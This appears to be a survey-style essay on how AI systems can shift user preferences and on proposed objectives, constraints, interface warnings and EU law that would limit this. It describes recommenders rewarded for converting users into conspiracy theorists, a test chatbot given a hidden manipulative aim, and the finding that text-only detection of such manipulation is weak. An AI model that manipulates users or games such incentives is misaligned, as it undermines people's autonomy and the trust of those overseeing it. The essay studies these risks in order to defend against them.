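If current preferences are a poor target, the assistant could instead serve idealised ones, by estimating what Ruth would want if she knew more and thought harder. This would correct for false beliefs and hasty choices, but it would give the assistant a great deal of authority. The assistant could override her requests by appealing to a better-informed Ruth whom nobody can consult. It would also have to choose between her idealised selves whenever her values had really changed.

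Zhi-Xuan's group argues that AI alignment should not target preferences, and that AI systems should instead follow norms suited to their role, as people do in their jobs. A good therapist changes her patients' desires without first deciding which of their selves is the real one. She follows rules about consent, honesty and dependence that her profession has debated for decades.

According to the group, developers already do something like this, though they don't describe it that way. They usually instruct annotators to pick the more helpful or less harmful of two chatbot replies, rather than the one they would enjoy more, so the annotators' answers are evidence about a standard for assistants.

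For a general-purpose assistant, the group proposes the ideal of a good assistant, one that doesn't assume it knows what someone wants or that her preferences in one situation carry over to another. When a choice is hard because the options are good in different ways, it helps her understand them and doesn't pretend to know which is best. When her passing requests conflict with her values, it puts her values first. It lets those values develop without manipulating them, and it refuses to harm other people for her.

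The weak point is the instruction to let values develop in acceptable ways, because it assumes we already know which ways are acceptable. The group leaves that to society to work out. This can settle some cases, since people can agree that an assistant shouldn't hide Ruth's good dinners from her without agreeing on a theory of legitimate change. Agreement will be harder on companions and persuasive feeds, where users, companies and parents want different things. AI systems can also change the norms that are supposed to govern them.

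A more radical view is that there is often no finished preference for an assistant to find. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct preferences from their values and reasons as they decide. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that AI systems help shape what people come to intend, so a system that always does what people intend can still be unsafe. They want developers to treat protecting people's long-term agency, their ability to control their own future, as a separate goal.

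They support this with simulations in which AI systems drastically changed the goals of simulated people, even though the AI's influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The simulated people were simple learning programs, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to real users. But a weak influence that always acts in the same direction can plausibly matter more than strong ones that cancel out.

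Agency is also hard to define, because people often exercise it by closing off options. Someone who marries, has children or learns the violin has less time for other things. If agency meant having as many options as possible, an assistant should advise against all three. A usable definition would need to distinguish the commitments people make from the options they lose without noticing.

The three approaches would treat Ruth differently in month six, when she says she no longer cares about cooking. An assistant serving her idealised preferences would estimate whether she would still say so after seeing her full log, and order the takeaway if it thought she would. A good assistant would have shown her the log from the start, and would now ask whether she still wants help with her original goal. An assistant designed to protect her agency would focus most on whether she could still cook if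 she changed her mind, and might suggest she cook an easy dinner once a week so she doesn't forget how.

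## Objectives and limits for preferences that can change

A developer who wants an assistant to respect Ruth's original goal of cooking more still has to train it on some score. Scoring each step by what she wants at that moment can reward the system for changing what she wants, while scoring every step by what she wanted at the start can reward it for keeping her from changing. Carroll and colleagues examined six other objectives. Researchers have also tried to cancel the reward a system earns by changing people, to cap how much it changes them, and to warn people while an AI is trying to influence them.

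### Six other ways to keep score

Let *rₜ*(θ) be the score that a person in cognitive state θ would give to what happens at step *t*. The objectives differ mainly in which θ they use.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Purpose | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward | *r₀*(θ_H) + *r₁*(θ_H) + …, where θ_H is her state at the end | People often judge best in hindsight | Only her last self counts, and the system can influence who that is |
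| Natural-shift reward | The sum over all *t* and θ of P(θₜ = θ given inaction) × *rₜ*(θ) | She can change, but the system gains nothing by making its judge more generous | It can still push her into a life she comes to hate |
| Constrained real-time reward | *r₀*(θ₀) + *r₁*(θ₁) + …, using only policies that leave the probabilities of θ₀, θ₁, … as they would be under inaction | It rules out influence altogether | It often leaves the system nothing to do |
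| Myopic reward | *rₜ*(θₜ), one step at a time | A system that ignores the future can't plan to profit from changing her | Some influence pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | *r₀*(θ\*) + *r₁*(θ\*) + …, for one chosen state θ\* | Someone is confident that this state judges best | Somebody has to choose θ\*, and the system may still move her away from it |
| ParetoUD | No sum: by every θ she could reach, the policy must do at least as well as inaction | No version of her is worse off for having the system | It may permit only inaction |

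Final reward is the easiest of these objectives to exploit. Under the real-time objective, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist takes three steps to earn more reward than leaving him alone. Under final reward it takes one step, because Bob scores the first video after it has converted him. He gives the video +100, whereas he would have given inaction +10 if left alone. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary training on human feedback resembles final reward. Annotators score a chatbot's reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

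Natural-shift reward evaluates each step using the preferences a person would have had without the system, which mostly fixes lock-in. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, one step of inaction would return him to his natural self, so the system shows him one more video and then stops. But the system still pushes Derek into becoming a poet. Without it, he would have kept his ambition, and poetry scores highly by that standard even if he hates living as a poet. The objective also rewards serving clickbait indefinitely. A user who saw only ordinary news would never have become disillusioned, so the system keeps scoring its clickbait as if she still trusted it.

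Adding a ban on influence to the real-time objective prevents all of this, but it also rules out influence we might want. An AI maths tutor, for example, could not make its students keener on maths than they would otherwise have been. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues worked through, the only policy the ban allowed was to do nothing.

Ignoring the future is only a partial safeguard. A myopic system leaves natural Bob alone, but it keeps showing conspiracy theories to the converted Bob, serves clickbait, and pushes Derek into poetry, because each of these actions scores best at the next step.

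Privileged reward suits someone who is sure which version of a person to trust. Carroll and colleagues give the example of "coherent extrapolated volition", a 2004 proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, under which an AI would pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Nobody can put a person into that state and ask what she wants. Even a good choice of θ\* doesn't mean the person will ever have those preferences. If θ\* is Derek's ambitious self, the system still turns him into a poet, and he is miserable.

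### When every version of a person has a veto

The "UD" in ParetoUD stands for unambiguous desirability. To apply it, we add up a policy's score over all steps, using one version of the person throughout, and compare the total with that for inaction:

total(policy; θ) ≥ total(inaction; θ), for every reachable θ

A cognitive state is reachable if at least one policy could produce it. When several policies pass, the system must choose a Pareto efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy is better according to one θ and at least as good according to all the others.

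Bob's two selves show how little this can leave. Suppose that a system shows him conspiracy theories on *k* out of H steps and does nothing on the others. The totals are

natural Bob: 10(H − *k*) − 100*k* = 10H − 110*k*

conspiracy theorist Bob: −100(H − *k*) + 100*k* = −100H + 200*k*

Inaction means *k* = 0. The conspiracy theorist would welcome every video, but each one loses 110 points by natural Bob's standard. Any *k* above zero therefore fails that standard, and the system can only leave Bob alone. That seems right for Bob, but the same numbers apply to Diana's personal trainer, so it is never allowed to nudge her off the sofa. Even a small chance of a nudge fails, because the totals are expected values.

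The objective permits more when a person's selves agree about something. In another example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Each possible future Taylor prefers their own career, but both of them, and Taylor now, think that staying stuck is worst. An assistant may therefore encourage either career. ParetoUD doesn't determine which, because it never adds one self's scores to another's. For the same reason, multiplying the conspiracy theorist's scores by a thousand wouldn't change what ParetoUD permits, whereas under the real-time objective it would make converting Bob score even higher.

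Less appealingly, the veto extends to selves who would exist only if the system misbehaved. Suppose the system could also offer Bob fact-checks, which natural Bob scores at +20 and the conspiracy theorist at −150. Natural Bob prefers them to inaction, but the conspiracy theorist prefers inaction, which he scores at −100. His objection rules out the fact-checks because the system could have created him, even though a well-behaved system never would.

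Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it is conservative, and suggest that when only inaction passes its test, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. That question is useful for a persuasive companion for children, but it is a worse guide to addiction treatment, which would fail the same test if the patient objected while craving.

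### Removing the reward for changing someone

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) avoid having to say which preferences people should have. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action, such as a user's political beliefs. It may be inappropriate for a company to rank those beliefs, and leaving them out of the reward function isn't enough, because a system rewarded for clicks can still gain by changing beliefs that affect what users click on.

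The researchers draw a causal diagram with arrows from the system's action to everything it affects, and from there to the reward. They use a theorem that such a diagram allows an incentive to control something only if a path runs from the action, through that thing, to the reward. So they cut the arrows that lead to the delicate part. The system chooses its action *a* to maximise

U(*a*, Z under the default action)

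where U is the total reward and Z is the delicate part of the world. In other words, training credits the action with the reward it would have earned if the user's preferences had developed as they would have under some default.

Suppose Omar's video app can show him either a mixture of cooking videos, which is the default, or mostly Sichuan ones. He would click on 40 videos a month from the mixture. With the tastes the mixture gives him, he would click on 30 a month from the Sichuan feed, but once that feed had changed his tastes, he would click on 60. Ordinary training compares 60 with 40 and chooses Sichuan. The path-specific objective compares 30 with 40 and chooses the mixture, because it ignores the extra clicks that come from changing his tastes. If Omar had already loved Sichuan food and would have clicked on 60 without any change in his tastes, both objectives would choose Sichuan,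 so the path-specific objective still rewards the app for finding tastes he already has.

But it doesn't stop the app from creating one by accident. If Omar would have clicked on 45 Sichuan videos even if his tastes stayed the same, the app would show him the videos to get those clicks, and his tastes would still change. So the method is safe only if the delicate part is also what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that comes apart when pressed in the right places but survives fumbling, or even being used as a mallet.

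Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and hear from many sides. Habits seem easier to change by accident. An app that offers Ruth takeaway at 6:40 every evening because that is when she gets home could create a habit as effectively as an app designed to create one. Farquhar and colleagues say that proving stability is an open problem, though a single bad outcome from ordinary behaviour can disprove it.

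### Penalising a change of taste

A developer could also keep the reward for influence and subtract a penalty. Carroll and colleagues tested this on the simulated users whose tastes drift towards whatever makes their feeds more enjoyable. The penalty is large when a recommender's choices suit a user's new tastes much better than they suit her initial tastes, or the tastes she would have developed with a random feed.

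They trained one penalised recommender using the true rules for how the simulated users changed, and another using a neural network's estimate of those rules, which is closer to what a company could do. The scores below use the true rules.

| Preferences used for scoring | No penalty | Penalty, true rules | Penalty, estimated rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own at each moment | 7.49 | 5.28 | 5.48 |
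| Her initial ones | −0.08 | 6.21 | 5.61 |
| Those she would have had with a random feed | −1.09 | 4.57 | 4.43 |

The penalty cost about 30% of long-run engagement, but it turned the other two scores from negative to clearly positive.

A recommender can be expected to do well by standards it was trained to meet. The last column is more useful, because it shows that the network's estimates were good enough to train a much safer recommender. The estimates were also more accurate for the penalised systems than for the unpenalised one, for which they were too favourable. This may be because a system that shifts people a lot takes them into states that are rare in the network's data. If so, such estimates would be least reliable for the systems that most need checking.

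### How people would have changed anyway

Both methods depend on knowing how someone's preferences would have developed without the system's influence. Suppose Omar clicked on three out of ten cooking videos in January and six in June, but would have reached five without the feed because of a television series. The feed is responsible for only one of the three extra clicks. A company that measures from January will penalise the feed for all three, and the feed can then lower its penalty by hiding cooking videos from Omar, which could prevent a change that would have happened without it. A company that wrongly believes he would have reached six anyway will not penalise the feed for the change it caused.

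Keeping some users on a default feed would show how people change on average. A path-specific objective is harder to measure because it should count only some of a recommendation's effects. Suppose Omar watches one Sichuan video, which leads him to watch another. The objective should count his click on the second video but not the change in taste that the video causes. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to know how many clicks he would produce if he had watched the second video but his tastes had developed as though he hadn't. No experiment can put him in both situations at once. Farquhar and colleagues cite a theorem that experiments can't determine these effects beyond a single step. Developers have to calculate them from a causal model that they can't fully check against data.

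Someone also has to choose the default. Carroll and colleagues used a random feed, which no company would offer. People who stop using one video app may open another, so for many users, having no feed is not the realistic alternative. The choice is even harder for someone who has used the feed for years, because it has already influenced her tastes and the accounts she follows. Comparison groups have a similar problem, since a user on the default feed still talks to friends on the ordinary one.

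### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran start from the view that AI systems will change people's preferences whatever developers do. In *Constructive Alignment*, they treat alignment as a control problem, like keeping a process within safe limits, and track five things at each step:

- *x*, the state of the world, such as what is in Ruth's fridge.
- θ, her preferences, in four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values.
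- *b*, her beliefs about the world, such as how often her dinners go wrong.
- *a*, the system's action, such as suggesting a recipe.
- *m*, the interaction structure, meaning how the system presents information and asks for input. Designers choose this, for example by adding a one-tap order button.

In this model, θ excludes the beliefs and moods that it includes in a DR-MDP. Separating beliefs from θ is useful in principle because an assistant that hides a fitness tracker's subscription fee then counts as distorting *b*, not as changing θ.

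The system tries to maximise its estimate of a person's well-being over the whole interaction, but may use only policies that meet certain constraints. One limits inner conflict:

D(θ₀, *s₀*) + γD(θ₁, *s₁*) + γ²D(θ₂, *s₂*) + … ≤ ε

D measures how strongly the layers disagree about what to do in situation *s*, which here means *x* and *b* together. The discount γ makes conflict further in the future count for less, and ε is the most conflict the system may cause or leave in place. In Kanwal and Tran's example, a man works for money to support his family, until the long hours start to harm them. A system could help by suggesting that he revise the goal of earning more.

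The constraint on later regret applies to the person at the end, in state θ_T. If she would have preferred some readily available alternative to what happened, her dissatisfaction must stay below a set limit.

Ruth's cooking assistant could do the wrong thing and still satisfy both constraints. It could easily end the conflict between her wanting takeaway and seeing herself as a cook by convincing her that she was never much of a cook. In month six she would feel no conflict and regret nothing. The assistant therefore also needs constraints that it can't satisfy just by getting her to give in.

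One candidate constraint is that the expected error in any belief that shapes Ruth's preferences must not grow. Ruth burned one dinner and then cooked eleven good ones, a failure rate of about 8%. If the assistant's reminders lead her to believe that 40% of her dinners fail, it has broken this constraint, even though every reminder was true. The constraint does not cover moral disagreements or the takeaway offer at 6:40, which can build a habit without giving her any false belief.

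Under the last constraint, the less certain a system is about what someone wants, the more it should preserve her ability to shape her own future. Kanwal and Tran give no formula for this. They mention existing measures of how strongly a person's actions affect what happens next, but add that a suitable measure would also have to cover her freedom to change her beliefs and values.

### Working out an influence budget

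The remaining option is to limit influence directly. Kanwal and Tran compare a person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline policy. The gap at each step must stay below a cap, δ, and the sum of the gaps must not exceed a budget, B.

Suppose we could measure Ruth's preference for takeaway over cooking on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the assistant, it would stay at 0.30. The developer sets δ at 0.15 and B at 0.40 over six months.

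| Month | With the assistant | Gap | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.48 |

Ruth's preference stops changing in month three and the gap never reaches the cap, but the total still exceeds the budget in month five because the formula counts a lasting change again every month. A budget of 0.40 allows a constant gap of about 0.067 over six months, but less than 0.007 over five years. A developer therefore has to decide how long the relationship will last before choosing B.

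Kanwal and Tran's cap limits the distance from the baseline, although they intend it to limit the speed of change. It allows a jump of 0.14 in the first month, but a steady drift of 0.01 a month would eventually exceed it, however large the cap. To limit speed, they would have to cap how much the distance can change from one month to the next.

The formula also compares averages, so it can miss changes that cancel out. If an assistant were equally likely to move Ruth to 0.10 or to 0.50, her expected preference would still be 0.30 and the measured gap would be zero. Similarly, a company that averaged over all its users could fail to notice that its feed was moving left-wing users further left and right-wing users further right.

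The budget also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. If Ruth came to love cooking and her preference for takeaway fell to 0.18, that would use as much of the budget as a rise to 0.42. Kanwal and Tran propose choosing a baseline that suits the purpose, such as a human tutor for educational software. If the baseline were a good cooking teacher, Ruth's new love of cooking might use none of the budget, while an assistant that left her preference at 0.30 would use some. They concede that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline when someone's existing path involves addiction, violence or discrimination. In such cases, most of the moral judgement goes into choosing the baseline.

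No such scale exists for Ruth's preference, and Kanwal and Tran leave almost every quantity in their formulas open. They don't say how to divide θ into layers, how to measure conflict, regret or factual error, which distance to use between preferences, or how high to set any of the limits. A system would have to infer θ and *b* from what people say and do, and asking people what they want can change the answer. As a substitute, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing what someone would choose in one fixed situation under the two policies. Researchers could measure that, but they would again be relying on behaviour, which mixes what people want with the mistakes they make.

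The framework is best understood as a list of things to measure, and nobody has yet tested it on a working system. Kanwal and Tran argue that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a translation tool would need few of these checks and an AI companion that remembers its user for years would need many more.

### Warning people during the conversation

Designers can change the interaction structure without measuring anyone's desires. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that warns people about manipulation as it happens. They had 488 American adults ask a chatbot for advice on one of eight topics. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful aim, such as getting someone who asked about managing money to make high-risk decisions.

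About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others saw a notice after the chatbot's third reply, warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under a reply showed whether the chatbot was applying emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could click to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it might be influencing them, and the hidden aim it served. A summary counted the tactics used so far.

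Participants rated how true they thought a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Those with the ordinary window moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, and those with the warnings moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The warnings had a smaller effect on whether participants planned to follow the advice than on how ethical they thought the chatbot was.

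This worked much better than warning people about biased writing assistants, which barely reduced the shift in their attitudes. One likely reason is that those warnings were general, while these pointed to a particular phrase and explained its purpose. But people who have just read that a chatbot is manipulating them may also be reluctant to report that it changed their mind.

The warnings were also unrealistically accurate. The chatbot planned each tactic before writing its reply, and the interface based its warnings on that plan. A company checking someone else's chatbot wouldn't have the plan. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies from the text alone, their agreement was moderate, between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model's labels agreed with theirs barely better than chance, at 0.01 to 0.11. If a model learned during training to steer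 people, there may be no written plan to read.

Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show how the warnings would affect trust in an honest one. An interface that made people dismiss all advice could have produced the same 78%. The experiment also lasted one session and measured beliefs, so it doesn't show whether warnings can protect a desire. Such warnings would suit Ruth's selective reminders, since a tag could show her that the assistant had left out eleven good dinners. They seem less suited to a habit, because the offer would still arrive at 6:40 even if the person knew why.

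Even with the warnings, participants did not resist in about 40% of their messages. They challenged the advice about six times as often as they challenged the chatbot's motives. Smith and colleagues argue that users shouldn't have to keep defending themselves against the same system, and that the model should drop its hidden aim when a user asks it to stop.

### What EU law prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must lead someone to a decision she would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The article also bans systems that distort behaviour in a similarly harmful way by exploiting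 vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect, but neither mentions preferences. A system that changes what someone wants therefore breaks these rules only if the change comes from a prohibited method, affects her behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. Ruth's extra takeaways would probably not meet these conditions. In a more serious case, a regulator would still have to establish what the person would have decided without the system.
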